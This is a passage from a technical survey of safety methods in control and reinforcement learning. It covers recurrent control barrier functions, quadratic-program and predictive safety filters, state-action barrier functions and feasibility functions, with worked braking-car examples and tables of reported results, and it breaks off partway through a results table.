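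The algorithm has the same gap as the theorem, because the input that passes the second stage need not be the one that passes the third. If the sample for the train contained its lowest and highest constant speeds, the algorithm would accept nearly half the track. The program can correct this without extra simulation by running both tests on the same trajectory. A user who wants a proof also has to repeat the last stage until it removes nothing, as with the Kuramoto algorithm.

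### The evasion experiment

In the test case, two aircraft move in two dimensions at the same constant speed v. One flies straight, and the other, the evader, can turn at up to one radian per second. The three state variables are their relative heading and the two coordinates of their relative position. The aircraft collide if they come within a distance of 1, and the aim is to find all states from which the evader cannot avoid a collision.

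Liu and Mallada used τ = 1 second and 3,000 sampled inputs per cell. They compared their algorithm with a Hamilton–Jacobi solver, which computes the every-input tube from a partial differential equation on a grid. They used the solver's result on the finest grid as the reference for the unsafe volume.

| Minimum cell size | Unsafe volume found, Hamilton–Jacobi | Unsafe volume found, recurrent set | Time, Hamilton–Jacobi | Time, recurrent set |
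|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.111 | 51.0% | 100% | 0.02 s | 0.13 s |
| 0.370 | 90.0% | 100% | 0.19 s | 0.61 s |
| 0.123 | 95.3% | 100% | 2.33 s | 3.19 s |
| 0.041 | 100% (reference) | 100% | 83.73 s | 19.75 s |

The recurrent method was about four times as fast on the finest grid but slower on the other three. The coarse Hamilton–Jacobi solutions missed part of the unsafe region, so someone who used one as a safety map would trust some states from which a collision is inevitable. The recurrent method missed none of the reference volume, so the gap in the theorem caused no visible harm on this problem. However, the coverage runs used α = β = 0.05 and the timing runs used α = 1, so the table does not describe a single configuration.

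A method that errs towards declaring states unsafe can also score 100 per cent easily, since a program that declared every state unsafe would do so on all four grids with almost no computation. A more useful measure is the volume gap, which is the excess of the declared unsafe volume over the true one, divided by the true one. Liu and Mallada plot it against τ for a minimum cell size of 0.370 but do not state values. They report that a smaller τ reduces the gap but makes computation time rise roughly exponentially. The plot does not cover the finest grid, the only one on which their method was faster, so the experiment does not show how much of the safe region a user loses in exchange for the shorter run.

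The gap is probably large on coarse grids, because the margin r·e^(Lt) scales with the cell's radius r. For v = 1, the Lipschitz constant in Euclidean distance is √2, so over one second the margin grows to 4.1 times the cell's radius. A cell of radius 0.370 then passes only if some trajectory from its centre ends more than 1.5 away from the unsafe cells, a distance greater than the collision radius. For a cell of radius 0.041, the required distance is 0.17. Liu and Mallada acknowledge that their sets over-approximate the danger and leave open how sampling density relates to error.

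### Enforcing the returns

An RCBF proves that suitable inputs exist but does not specify them. Van Wijk and colleagues build a safety filter that selects inputs so that the system visits a set at least every T seconds. Their motivation is navigation, where a drone may need to see a beacon only from time to time. In their simplest example, a vehicle moves along a line at a speed of at most 1 and can determine its position only where sin(x) ≥ 0. A filter that made this set invariant would keep the vehicle in the interval from 0 to π, where it starts. If the vehicle may go up to π seconds without determining its position, it can cross each gap at full speed and reach a goal at 9π/2.

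The filter uses a backup policy and a return time T_b shorter than T. Let S = {h ≥ 0} be the set to visit, and let h_r(x) be the value of h after following the backup policy from x for T_b seconds. The filter imposes the ordinary barrier condition on h_r, so the backup policy can always return the system to S in T_b seconds. A clock measures the time since the last visit. When it reaches T − T_b, the backup policy takes over and returns the system to S by the time the clock reaches T.

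The filter still makes a set invariant, but that set is {h_r ≥ 0}, which is usually much larger than S. To evaluate the barrier condition, the filter must simulate the backup policy at every control step and compute how the endpoint depends on the current state. The proof also assumes that the backup policy returns every state of S to S after T_b seconds. van Wijk and colleagues state this assumption for T instead, but a backup policy that keeps S invariant satisfies both versions.

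In simulation, a drone flew in a vertical plane through two racing gates, with seven beacons and a camera with a 30-degree field of view. With T = 6 and T_b = 2.2 seconds, it could fly for 3.8 seconds without a beacon in view before the backup took over, and the backup took over twice. The drone passed both gates and never went more than six seconds without seeing a beacon. The filter guarantees only that the drone sees a beacon at least every six seconds. It does not prevent collisions with obstacles between sightings, so a designer has to add an obstacle-avoidance constraint to both the filtered flight and the backup manoeuvre.

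### Recurrent tracking functions for layered controllers

Many robots use a layered controller. An upper layer plans with a reduced model in which it can set the velocity directly, and a lower layer tracks that velocity. A CBF for the reduced model is far easier to find than one for the full dynamics, but the robot does not follow the commanded velocity perfectly. Liu and Mallada, in their paper on tracking functions, ask when safety in the reduced model carries over to the real robot.

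Let z be the position, h(z) a CBF for the reduced model with κ(h) = α·h, and e the true velocity minus the commanded one. If C is an upper bound on the length of the gradient of h, then

dh/dt ≥ −α·h − C·|e|.

Suppose that the error decays as |e(t)| ≤ M·|e(0)|·e^(−βt) with β > α. Integrating gives

h(t) ≥ e^(−αt)·(h(0) − C·M·|e(0)|/(β − α)).

The robot therefore stays safe if h(0) ≥ C·M·|e(0)|/(β − α), which means that it starts far enough from the obstacle for its tracking error to decay before it gets there.

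Earlier methods certify the decay with a Lyapunov function of the error. Liu and Mallada say designers can construct such a function systematically only for fully actuated robots. They replace it with a recurrent tracking function V, which lies between two positive multiples of |e| and satisfies e^(βt)·V ≤ V(0) at some time t within τ, though it may rise in between. If the tracking error is exponentially stable, any norm of the error qualifies if τ is long enough, by the same argument as for recurrent Lyapunov functions. They then show that −V + α_e·h, for a suitable constant α_e, is an RCBF. With V = |e|, its superlevel set consists of the starting states that satisfy the condition above. Trajectories may leave this set for up to τ while the error rises, but h stays non-negative throughout.

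The safety proof uses only M and β, so a designer who already knows them does not need V. A designer who knows only that V recurs has to derive M from the recurrence. In the two-state example, the corresponding constant was about 76,000 at a rate of 0.5. The required starting distance is proportional to M, so a bound of that size would certify almost no states.

Liu and Mallada tested the method on a point mass in the plane, controlled through its acceleration. The mass had to reach a goal past two circular obstacles of radius 0.5, and h was the distance to the nearer obstacle. The commanded velocity was 1.8 times the displacement to the goal, adjusted where necessary to satisfy the barrier condition, and the acceleration was −8·e. They give β = 2.45 and M = 3.24.

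| α | Starting distance required, as a multiple of the initial error | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.66 | No collision |
| 1 | 2.23 (the start did not satisfy this) | Collision |
| 5 | None is enough, since α > β | Collision |

The outcomes agree with the theorem, but its assumption does not hold in this simulation. Suppose the robot is one unit from the goal, far from any obstacle, and moving at exactly the commanded velocity. Then e(0) = 0, and the assumed bound requires the error to stay at zero. But the command shrinks as the robot approaches the goal, and the controller decelerates only in response to an error, so an error has to appear. It peaks at about 0.30 after a quarter of a second, compared with an initial speed of 1.8. No values of M and β make the bound true, so the safe run at α = 0.5 illustrates the theorem but is not an instance of it.

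A designer could fix this by adding the command's rate of change to the acceleration. If the command is smooth and the motors are strong enough, the error then decays exactly as e^(−8t), so M = 1 and β = 8. For α = 0.5, the required starting distance falls from 1.66 to 0.13 times the initial error.

Liu and Mallada instead treat the changing command as a disturbance whenever the barrier condition modifies it. The error then decays only to some level μ, and the guarantee covers an enlarged safe set, so the robot may enter an obstacle by a limited depth. If the robot starts in a state that satisfies the original condition, the differential inequality above limits this depth to C·μ/α. The paper's margin is larger by a factor of e^(βτ)·(2β − α)/(β − α), about 26 for α = 0.5 and τ = 1, partly because it also allows more starting states. A designer who needs real clearance can enlarge each obstacle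 by C·μ/α before constructing the CBF.

### How much information recurrence requires

Liu and Mallada justify their approach by claiming that enforcing recurrence requires lower data rates than enforcing invariance. They refer to work by Sibai and Mallada, who consider a controller that receives information about the state over a channel of limited capacity. If the controller needs only a few different input signals to handle all starting states, it needs only a few bits to choose among them.

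Let N(T) be the smallest number of input signals needed so that, from every state in a set Q, at least one signal makes the trajectory visit Q in every period of length τ up to time T. The recurrence entropy is the long-run growth rate of log₂ N(T), in bits per unit of time. The full definition allows visits to a slightly enlarged Q and then shrinks the enlargement to zero. Invariance entropy is the same quantity for signals that keep the trajectory in Q the whole time, and it is infinite if no signals can do that.

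Sibai and Mallada prove that recurrence entropy is never larger than invariance entropy, since any signal that keeps the state in Q also makes it visit Q. Recurrence entropy does not increase as τ gets longer, and it approaches invariance entropy as τ goes to zero. They also prove a lower bound. Recurrent trajectories stay within a limited distance of Q, so recurrence takes at least as much information as keeping the state within that distance.

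The lower bound can remove the advantage completely. For dx/dt = x + u on the interval from −1 to 1, with inputs strong enough to hold the state there, two trajectories under the same signal separate as e^t. To stay in a bounded region until time T, both must start within a constant times e^(−T) of each other, so the number of signals must grow like e^T. This growth corresponds to 1.44 bits per second for any τ, the same rate that invariance requires.

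The train is at the other extreme. It cannot stay near km 0, so the invariance entropy of S is infinite. But a constant speed of 4 km per minute brings it back every minute from any starting position, so a single signal is enough and the recurrence entropy is zero. Recurrence never needs a higher data rate than invariance, and sometimes needs a much lower one. The train also passes through the unsafe stretch on every lap, so a low data rate does not imply safety.

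For an n-dimensional system, Sibai and Mallada bound the entropy from above by n·L/ln 2, where L is the Lipschitz constant over the region that recurrent trajectories visit. Their control algorithm makes trajectories recurrent asymptotically at a data rate equal to this bound plus n times the desired speed of convergence. If Q is already control invariant, the best version of the bound equals the known one for invariance, so the algorithm does not demonstrate a saving in that case. The result concerns communication while the controller runs, whereas the number of simulations needed to certify a recurrent set depends on τ, L and n, and can be very large even when the entropy is zero.

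## Keeping a safe input available

At every control step, a safety filter searches the allowed inputs that satisfy the barrier condition for the one closest to the policy's choice. If the designer got the input limits wrong, there may be no such input.

### The filter as a quadratic program

At state x, the learned policy proposes π(x), and the filter solves

minimise |u − π(x)|² over u in U, subject to ∇h(x)·f(x, u) ≥ −κ(h(x)).

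Many vehicle and robot models have the form f(x, u) = f0(x) + G(x)·u, which makes the barrier condition linear in u. If U is a box or another convex set with flat sides, choosing u is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem with fast solvers.

Without input limits, the solution has a closed form. Let a be the margin by which π(x) satisfies the condition, negative if it does not, and let b = G(x)ᵀ∇h(x), which measures how the input affects dh/dt. If a ≥ 0, the filter leaves π(x) unchanged. Otherwise it applies π(x) − (a/|b|²)·b, which satisfies the condition with equality. This fails only if b = 0, when the input has no immediate effect on h.

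Input limits can also make the barrier condition impossible to meet, because all the inputs that satisfy it may lie outside U. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Critical Control using Optimal-decay Control Barrier Function with Guaranteed Point-wise Feasibility*, give a simple test for a flat-sided U. A state x is pointwise feasible, meaning that some input in U satisfies the condition there, if and only if at least one corner of U satisfies it.

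### A car with weaker brakes than expected

The function h = d − v²/16 from the first section suits a car that can brake at 8 m/s². Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 5 m/s². At 12 m/s and 10 metres from the wall, h = 10 − 9 = 1, so the state counts as safe. But the car needs 12²/10 = 14.4 metres to stop, so a crash is unavoidable even though the car has not yet violated any constraint.

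Since dh/dt = −v·(1 + u/8), the barrier condition with κ(h) = a·h becomes

u ≤ −8·(1 − a·h/v).

With a = 1, the car would have to brake at 7.3 m/s² and the program has no solution, while with a = 5, it would have to brake at only 4.7 m/s² and the program has one. The crash is unavoidable in both cases, so the car can be unsafe even when the program has a solution at the present state. At h = 0, κ no longer matters, and a moving car would have to brake at 8 m/s².

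The function h = d − v²/10 uses the correct braking limit, and it equals −4.4 at this state. Full braking keeps h constant, so the filter has a solution wherever h is at least zero.

### Letting the decay rate vary

Engineers often respond to an infeasible program by relaxing the barrier condition. The optimal-decay CBF of Zeng and colleagues does this by adding a variable ω to the program:

minimise |u − π(x)|² + p·(ω − ω0)² over u in U and ω, subject to dh/dt ≥ −ω·κ(h).

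Here ω0 is the preferred decay rate and p is the penalty for departing from it. Wherever h > 0, a large enough ω satisfies the condition for any input, so the program has a solution. At h = 0, ω·κ(h) is zero for every ω, so the condition reduces to the original requirement.

The wet-road car illustrates the difference between pointwise and persistent feasibility. The table tracks the car's motion under full braking from the state above, with κ(h) = h.

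| Time | Distance to wall | Speed | h | Smallest ω that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10.0 m | 12.0 m/s | 1.00 | 4.5 |
| 0.10 s | 8.8 m | 11.5 m/s | 0.56 | 7.7 |
| 0.20 s | 7.7 m | 11.0 m/s | 0.14 | 30 |
| 0.23 s | 7.4 m | 10.9 m/s | 0.015 | 279 |
| 0.234 s | 7.3 m | 10.8 m/s | 0 | none |

Every state before the last is pointwise feasible for the relaxed program, but none is persistently feasible. The car hits the wall at 6.6 m/s after 1.07 seconds. A rapid rise in ω is a useful warning, but here it comes too late to prevent the collision.

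A filter can also take the system from a persistently feasible state to a hopeless one. At 12 m/s and exactly 14.4 metres from the wall, the car can stop only if it brakes fully at once. In this state, h = 5.4, so the ordinary filter with a = 1 requires braking at only 4.4 m/s². If the policy's input would keep the speed constant, the filter applies only that much braking, and a moment later the car can no longer stop in time.

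The same thing happened in a cruise-control simulation by Zeng and colleagues. A car that can brake at up to a quarter of gravitational acceleration starts at 32 m/s, 100 metres behind another car travelling at 16 m/s. The function h is the gap minus the distance the car covers in 1.8 seconds. The ordinary program became infeasible partway through. The optimal-decay version kept h positive with p = 10⁸, but with p = 100, h became negative after about four seconds. Under the simulated model, full braking from the start would have kept h above 15 metres. The starting state was therefore persistently feasible, but the filter with p = 100 braked too late.

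Zeng and colleagues state that their program remains feasible if the car starts in an invariant subset of the safe set. That subset must be invariant under the filtered controller, which depends on p and ω0. Control invariance is not enough, as the car at 14.4 metres shows.

### What the relaxation proves

The original proof covers only states with h > 0, but safety depends on the boundary, where h = 0. In *On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions*, Ong, Cohen and colleagues (2025) prove that if the gradient of h is nonzero on the boundary, the set {h ≥ 0} is invariant for a closed loop if and only if the relaxed inequality holds with some ω(x) ≥ 0. The set need not be bounded. In the earlier example dx/dt = x·y + 1, the function h = x is not a CBF, but it satisfies the relaxed inequality.

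If inputs are unlimited, the designer only has to check that h rises at the boundary states where the input has no effect on dh/dt. Ong and colleagues prove that the program then has a solution on the whole safe set, including the boundary, and that, under mild smoothness assumptions, the resulting controller is locally Lipschitz and makes the set invariant.

One example is a mass on a line whose position x must stay between −1 and 1, with its acceleration as the input. A standard construction gives h = −2·x·v + α(1 − x²), where v is the velocity and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. At x = 0, the input has no effect on dh/dt, which is −2v². Since h equals α(1) there at every speed, no fixed κ allows for every rate at which h can fall. The ordinary filter's input therefore grows without limit near x = 0. The relaxed filter avoids this because h is positive there and ω can adjust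 to the speed.

The guarantee still depends on unlimited force. If the mass crosses the middle at speed 10, it must decelerate at 50 or more to stop within the remaining unit of distance. With unlimited brakes, h = d − v²/16 would also pass the test at every boundary state where the car is moving. With real limits, the designer must check that at every boundary state some allowed input gives dh/dt ≥ 0. On the wet road, this condition fails at every positive speed.

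### Planning into a known safe set

For the car, the stopping distance gives the correct safe set. For most systems there is no such formula, and Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, put the practical limit for computing safe sets explicitly at three to four state variables. A predictive safety filter avoids this computation by planning from the present state at every step. It searches for inputs u_0, …, u_{N−1} that

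- keep u_0 as close as possible to the policy's proposal;
- are all allowed, and keep every predicted state within the constraints;
- bring the last predicted state x_N into a terminal set, from which a known policy can keep the system safe forever.

The filter applies u_0 and plans again at the next step. The terminal set can be small and simple, such as the states in which a drone hovers or a car stands still.

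If the model is exact, one feasible plan guarantees that all later programs have a solution. After the first input, the system is at the state x_1 that the plan predicted. The remaining inputs u_1, …, u_{N−1} still lead to the terminal set, and adding one input from the known policy keeps the system there and gives a new feasible plan of length N. This guarantee is called recursive feasibility. It makes the set of states with a feasible plan invariant under the filter, and nobody has to compute that set. If the solver doesn't finish in time at some step, the controller can use the plan built from the previous one.

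In the wet-road example, the filter plans six steps of half a second each, and its terminal set contains the states where the car stands still before the wall. The car is 20 metres away at 12 m/s, and the policy proposes to hold its speed. After one step at that speed, the car would have 14 metres left but would need 14.5 to stop with each input held for half a second. The filter therefore brakes at 0.4 m/s². Its plan then brakes at 5 m/s² for four steps and at 3.6 m/s² for the last, so the car stops exactly at the wall. At the next step, the last five of these inputs followed by zero acceleration are again a feasible plan.

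The filter can handle speeds of up to 15 m/s if there is enough room, although every state in the terminal set has speed zero. But with a horizon of only three steps, a car at 12 m/s cannot stop within the plan, so the filter finds no solution no matter how far away the wall is. A longer horizon or a larger terminal set solves this but requires more computation or more design work. Without a terminal condition, the plan can end in a state from which a crash is unavoidable, as in the emergency-braking experiment of Yang and colleagues.

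### Backup policies

A filter can also use a fixed backup policy instead of optimising a plan. It simulates applying the proposed input for one step and then following the backup policy. If this trajectory satisfies the constraints and ends in the terminal set, the filter accepts the proposed input. Otherwise it applies the backup policy, whose remaining trajectory is already known to be safe. Recursive feasibility follows as before. The recurrence filter of van Wijk and colleagues also relies on a backup policy, but uses it to guarantee that the system keeps returning to a set.

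Simulating one policy takes much less computation than searching over all plans, but the filter covers only states from which that policy works. For the car and the wall, full braking is the best backup, so the filter covers every state that a full search would. If the obstacle were a narrow post, the car might be able to steer round it from 10 metres away. A filter with a braking backup would miss that manoeuvre, but one that also optimises steering might find it.

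### Recovering when no plan exists

Both filters depend on the model. An unexpected gust or a patch of ice can push the system to a state with no feasible plan, and the program then returns no input. Robust versions allow for disturbances, but only up to a size or with a distribution that the designer specified in advance.

An obvious remedy is to allow each predicted state to violate its constraint by some amount, called a slack, and to make the slacks as small as possible. The program then always has a solution, but Wabersich and Zeilinger point out that it may never bring the system back to a state where the original program is feasible. Their predictive CBF changes the slack program in two ways:

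1. It tightens the constraints progressively along the plan. A state that was three steps ahead is only two steps ahead at the next control step, where the constraint is looser, so it needs less slack.
2. It replaces the terminal set with a terminal CBF that is also valid on a region around that set. If the plan ends outside the terminal set, this function provides an input that moves the state closer to it.

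The smallest weighted sum of slacks is a function of the current state. It is zero where a plan satisfies all the tightened constraints and positive elsewhere. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that this function is a CBF, apart from the sign convention. Where it is positive, it decreases at every step, so the system converges back to the set where the filter needs no slack. This holds only within a certain region and without further disturbances.

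At each control step, the computer first finds the smallest slacks, then the input closest to the policy's proposal that satisfies the constraints relaxed by those slacks. The smallest slacks depend only on the state, so the computer can find them while the policy computes its proposal.

Recovery is useful for constraints that a system can violate and survive, such as a minimum following distance. It does not help the car 10 metres from the wall, because no input prevents the crash.

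### State-action control barrier functions

In discrete time, even the one-step filter can be slow. Its constraint contains h(f(x, u)), and if h is a neural network or the dynamics are nonlinear, the set of inputs that satisfy it may be non-convex. A solver may then take too long or return a poor solution. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *State-Action Control Barrier Functions*, instead learn a function Q(x, u) of the state and the input together. In their sign convention, Q(x, u) ≤ 0 means that the filter may apply u at x. Q is a state-action CBF with safe set S if

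- S is not empty and contains no state that violates a constraint;
- at every x in S, some allowed input gives Q(x, u) ≤ 0;
- every allowed input with Q(x, u) ≤ 0 takes the system from x in S to another state in S.

The last two conditions make the filter recursively feasible, because every input it permits leads to a state where at least one input is again permitted. The function for the wet-road car does not guarantee this, because it permits inputs that lead to states where no input is permitted.

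The designer can choose the form of Q to suit the solver. He and colleagues make Q a convex quadratic function of u, with coefficients that neural networks compute from x. Finding the nearest permitted input is then a convex problem.

Training uses the planning idea from the predictive filter, but offline. It starts with a CBF whose small safe set serves as the terminal set. For each sampled pair (x, u), a program computes the next state and then the best k-step plan from there. The plan's value is either the highest value of the constraint function along the plan or the value of that CBF at the plan's end, whichever is larger. If the plan's value is at most zero, the input is safe. The networks learn to reproduce these values, so the filter need not plan while the system runs.

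The networks will not reproduce them exactly, so He and colleagues add a margin. Suppose the learned function differs from the true Q by at most Δ, and that at every state in S some allowed input gives Q ≤ −λ. The filter then requires the learned value to be at most −λ + Δ:

1. The input with Q ≤ −λ passes this test, so the program has a solution.
2. Any input that passes has a true Q of at most −λ + 2Δ. This is at most zero if Δ ≤ λ/2, so the next state is in S again.

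The guarantee requires a proven error bound Δ for every state and input in the region, so the designer again has to check a learned function everywhere. A larger margin allows for a larger error but generally shrinks the safe set. Restricting the networks to a quadratic form in u also limits how closely they can fit Q, which tends to increase Δ.

### A test with learned policies

*Learning-based control under constraints* (He, 2026) tested these filters on a simulated pendulum between elastic walls, with two state variables and a time step of 50 milliseconds. One policy was a neural network trained to imitate model predictive control (MPC), which plans several steps ahead at every time step. Another came from approximate dynamic programming (ADP), a form of reinforcement learning. Each simulation ran for 50 steps from one of 551 starting states near the edge of the safe set. The table shows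 how many trajectories violated a constraint, calculated from the reported safety rates.

| Filter | Violations, imitation policy | Violations, ADP policy | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 201 | 349 | 0.02 ms |
| Learned standard CBF | 201 | 331 | 2.3 to 2.4 ms |
| Quadratic Q, no margin | 165 | 291 | 1.0 to 1.1 ms |
| Quadratic Q, tightened constraints | 7 | 7 | 1.0 ms |
| Quadratic Q, margin λ | 0 | 0 | 0.9 to 1.0 ms |
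| General neural network Q, margin λ | 17 | 43 | 2.0 to 2.1 ms |

Most of the improvement comes from the margin. Without it, the quadratic Q still allowed 165 violations with the imitation policy. The standard CBF also had no margin, so the comparison does not show that a standard CBF with a margin would perform worse. The state-action form mainly saves time, since the quadratic filters took less than half as long as the standard one.

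He does not report how often the filters intervened, but the violations give a lower bound. The best filter must have changed at least one input in each of the 201 runs that the imitation policy would otherwise have failed, and in each of the 349 that the ADP policy would have failed. With this filter, the average cost fell from 99.7 to 98.8 for the imitation policy and from 125.1 to 101.9 for the ADP policy, whereas the filters without a margin raised it by up to 34 per cent.

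MPC took about 38 milliseconds per step, so it also fits within the 50-millisecond time step here. The filter's speed would matter more on a slower computer or a larger system. MPC violated a constraint from 164 starting states with a horizon of five steps, from 23 with six and from none with seven.

The thesis attributes the violations in the last row mainly to suboptimal solutions from the solver. This explanation is incomplete because, by the argument above, any input that satisfies the constraint is safe, even if far from the policy's proposal. Either the solver returned inputs that violated the constraint, or the learning error exceeded λ/2 somewhere. A filter can detect the first problem by evaluating Q at the returned input before applying it, but it needs a fallback if the check fails.

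The zeros in the table do not prove safety either. With λ = 0.05, the guarantee needs a learning error of at most 0.025 everywhere. If the 551 starting states were independent random draws, zero violations would give 95 per cent confidence that at most about 0.5 per cent of such states lead to a violation within 50 steps.

A filter based on Q does not need a model while it runs, because Q already accounts for the next state. He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, also learn Q without a model, using only recorded transitions. If a safe expert policy is available, they can guarantee safety as long as the learning error stays within a known bound. Without such a policy, they use reinforcement learning to find Q, much as others learn feasibility functions, but they cannot formally guarantee safety because nothing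 bounds the learning error.

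## Learning which states are feasible

The filters in the previous section must be given a safe set or a backup policy. Constrained reinforcement learning tries to learn the safe set together with the policy. It estimates which states allow the system to meet its constraints forever and maximises reward only in those states. In other states, the policy only tries to avoid or delay a violation.

### Feasible states and feasible policies

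A state is persistently feasible if some choice of inputs keeps the system within its constraints forever, and the viability kernel is the set of all such states. A policy is feasible at a state if following it from there keeps the system within its constraints forever. The wet-road car, which can brake at 5 m/s², needs 14.4 metres to stop from 12 m/s. At that speed and 20 metres from the wall, the state is persistently feasible, but a policy that holds the speed is not feasible there because the car reaches the wall after 1.7 seconds. The states where a policy is feasible form its feasible region, which lies inside the viability kernel and may be tiny for an untrained policy.

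Yang and colleagues treat the feasibility of states and of policies separately, because a partly trained policy may violate the constraints of the problem it is learning to solve. The distinction is unnecessary in theories of feasibility for model predictive control, where the policy is by definition a solution of the planning problem.

They also distinguish the constraints that apply in execution from those a designer imposes in planning or training. The task fixes the execution constraints, such as never hitting the wall, and these cover infinitely many steps. The designer replaces them with a planning condition on finitely many steps. A state is initially feasible if some policy meets the planning condition there. It is endlessly feasible if every policy that meets the condition at each step leads only to initially feasible states forever. This is stronger than persistent feasibility,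 which requires only that some policy works. The stronger version is useful because the optimiser selects among the permitted policies by reward.

Suppose the planning condition only rules out a collision within the next n steps of 0.1 seconds. At 12 m/s, the car is initially feasible from 5.4 metres with n = 5, from 9.5 metres with n = 10 and from 14.4 metres with n = 24. With n = 5, even a car at rest 20 metres from the wall is not endlessly feasible, because the condition allows it to speed up until it can no longer stop in time. Yang and colleagues prove that strengthening a planning condition shrinks the initially feasible region and enlarges the endlessly feasible one, as long as the condition is no stricter than the execution constraints. If the car's top speed is 12 m/s, both regions equal the viability kernel at n = 25.

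Nobody can check every permitted policy, so Yang and colleagues advise designers to choose a condition for which the two regions coincide. A condition can also be too strict, which keeps the system safe but makes the region smaller than it could be. In their braking task, a two-step collision condition is too weak and a CBF condition with a decay coefficient of 0.5 is too strict.

### Two ways to build a feasibility function

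A feasibility function F represents a region of feasible states as its zero-sublevel set {x : F(x) ≤ 0}. Yang and colleagues describe two ways to construct such a function.

The designer can choose F so that this set is control invariant. Examples of such an F are a CBF with its sign reversed and the safety index, which adds time derivatives of the constraint function so that the input affects the index's rate of change. Every input that satisfies the CBF condition leads to a state where some input satisfies it again, so the initially and endlessly feasible regions coincide. However, the set may be much smaller than the viability kernel.

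The alternative is to combine all future violations under a policy into one number. Let c(x) be 1 if x violates a constraint and 0 otherwise, and let g(x) be a constraint function that is positive exactly at the violating states. For the car, g = −d, where d is the distance to the wall. The table shows three such aggregates for the car at 12 m/s under full braking, with steps of 0.1 seconds and γ = 0.9. In the model, a car that reaches the wall continues through it until it stops.

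| Function | 10 m from the wall | 20 m from the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Cost value function, the sum of γ^t·c(x_t) over all steps t | 3.1 | 0 |
| Constraint decay function, γ^N with N the number of steps to the first violation | 0.31 | 0 |
| Hamilton–Jacobi function, the highest g(x_t) over all steps t | 4.4 | −5.6 |

All three are positive exactly where the policy eventually violates a constraint. The training methods mentioned earlier that bound the expected total cost rule out violations only if the bound is zero.

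Each function satisfies an equation that links its value at one state to its value at the next, so a designer can learn the function from recorded transitions without a model. Yang and colleagues recommend invariant-set functions for small systems with known dynamics, and aggregation functions for systems that are larger or have unknown dynamics.

### The constraint decay function

Let N(x) be the number of steps until a fixed policy first violates a constraint, starting from x. It is zero if x already violates one, and infinite if the policy never does. At any other state, N(x) = 1 + N(x′), where x′ is the next state. With F(x) = γ^N(x), this becomes

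F(x) = c(x) + (1 − c(x))·γ·F(x′).

Starting at 12 m/s, 10 metres from the wall, the braking car hits it after 1.07 seconds, so the first violation comes at step 11 and F = 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31. One step later F is 0.35, and it grows by a factor of 1/0.9 at each step until it reaches 1. If the car held its speed instead, the violation would come at step 9 and F would start at 0.39.

The right-hand side of the equation is a contraction. If two candidate functions differ by at most ε everywhere, inserting them on the right gives results that differ by at most γ·ε. Repeated insertion therefore converges to the one correct function from any starting guess. Replacing F(x′) by its minimum over all allowed inputs gives the best achievable value instead of one policy's value.

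The direction of the error depends on the starting guess. If the iteration starts from F = 0, then after k rounds it has found only the states that violate a constraint within k − 1 steps. Every other state still looks feasible, so stopping early can leave unsafe states marked as feasible.

### Hamilton–Jacobi values and the effect of discounting

The best Hamilton–Jacobi function satisfies

F(x) = max{g(x), min over u of F(x′)}.

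For the car, F = v²/10 − d, the negative of the barrier function that uses the correct braking limit. Because g measures distance, F also shows how close a safe trajectory comes to the wall, whereas the constraint decay function is zero at all feasible states.

The equation has many wrong solutions. Any constant at least as large as the highest value of g solves it, and if that constant is positive, it declares every state unsafe. Fisac and colleagues therefore introduced a discounted version in 2019, on which Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) build in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*. In the present sign convention it is

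F(x) = (1 − γ)·g(x) + γ·max{g(x), min over u of F(x′)}.

This is a contraction, but its solution is no longer the highest g. For the braking car, the solution is a weighted average of g on the way to the stop, and the early states lower it because the wall is still far off. At 12 m/s, the car is safe only if the wall is at least 14.4 metres away, but the discounted function classifies it as safe from 6.9 metres with γ = 0.9, from 13.2 metres with γ = 0.99 and from 14.39 metres with γ = 0.9999. With γ = 0.9, the car at 10 metres has the value −3.1, so it is classified as safe although it will crash.

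Users often compensate for this bias by requiring F ≤ −η for some margin η. With γ = 0.99, a margin of 1.2 metres is enough at 12 m/s, but 8.5 metres is needed at 24 m/s. The constraint decay function does not have this bias, because its exact zero set is the same for every γ.

### Feasible policy iteration

The feasible region and the best policy depend on each other, because rewards should count only inside the region and the region depends on the policy. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, improve both in turn. Each round has three steps:

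1. Compute the long-term reward of the current policy at each state.
2. Compute its feasibility function F, which gives its feasible region.
3. Update the policy. Outside the region, choose the input with the lowest F at the next state. Inside it, choose the input with the highest long-term reward among those that keep the next state in the region.

Suppose the car's initial policy is to hold its speed, so that the policy's feasible region contains only states in which the car is at rest. In any other state, full braking leaves the car slower and further from the wall than any other input would, so it delays the crash the longest and step 3 selects it. (Weaker braking may tie with it, because the function counts whole steps.) After this single update, the policy can stop the car from every state where stopping is possible, and its feasible region is the whole viability kernel. In later rounds,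 the policy may drive faster to gain reward, as long as it can still stop after the next step.

Yang and colleagues prove that the region never shrinks if there are finitely many states and inputs, the dynamics are deterministic and the calculations are exact. The update makes the right-hand side of the equation for F no larger than F at any state. Applying the new policy's equation repeatedly preserves this order and converges to the new policy's feasibility function, which is therefore no larger than the old one. By a similar argument, the reward inside the old region does not fall either.

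They also prove that after k rounds F differs from the best achievable function by at most γ^k times the initial difference. For the constraint decay function, the policy therefore keeps every feasible state safe for at least k − 1 steps. Once k reaches the number of states, the policy keeps them safe forever, because a deterministic trajectory that has not violated a constraint by then must be repeating itself.

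The neural version loses these guarantees. A network estimates the constraint decay function of the next state from the current state and input, and the program treats an input as feasible if the estimate is below 0.1. With γ = 0.99, as in the continuous tasks, this threshold corresponds to a first violation at least 230 steps away. Yang and colleagues argue that the threshold is valid when a system that can avoid violations for a finite number of steps can also avoid them forever. With γ = 0.9, the same threshold would correspond to only 22 steps. The program would then accept a state in which the car is 40 metres from the wall and moving at 24 m/s, even though it would hit the wall at 13 m/s under full braking.

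### Results on control tasks

The table gives the percentage of test runs that violated a constraint, averaged over three training runs. The two Lagrangian methods add the safety cost to the objective with an adjustable weight. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) imposes the safety constraint in each policy update.

| Method | Car following | Lane keeping | Pendulum | Planar quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
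| Feasible policy iteration with SAC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SAC, Lagrangian | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.9 |
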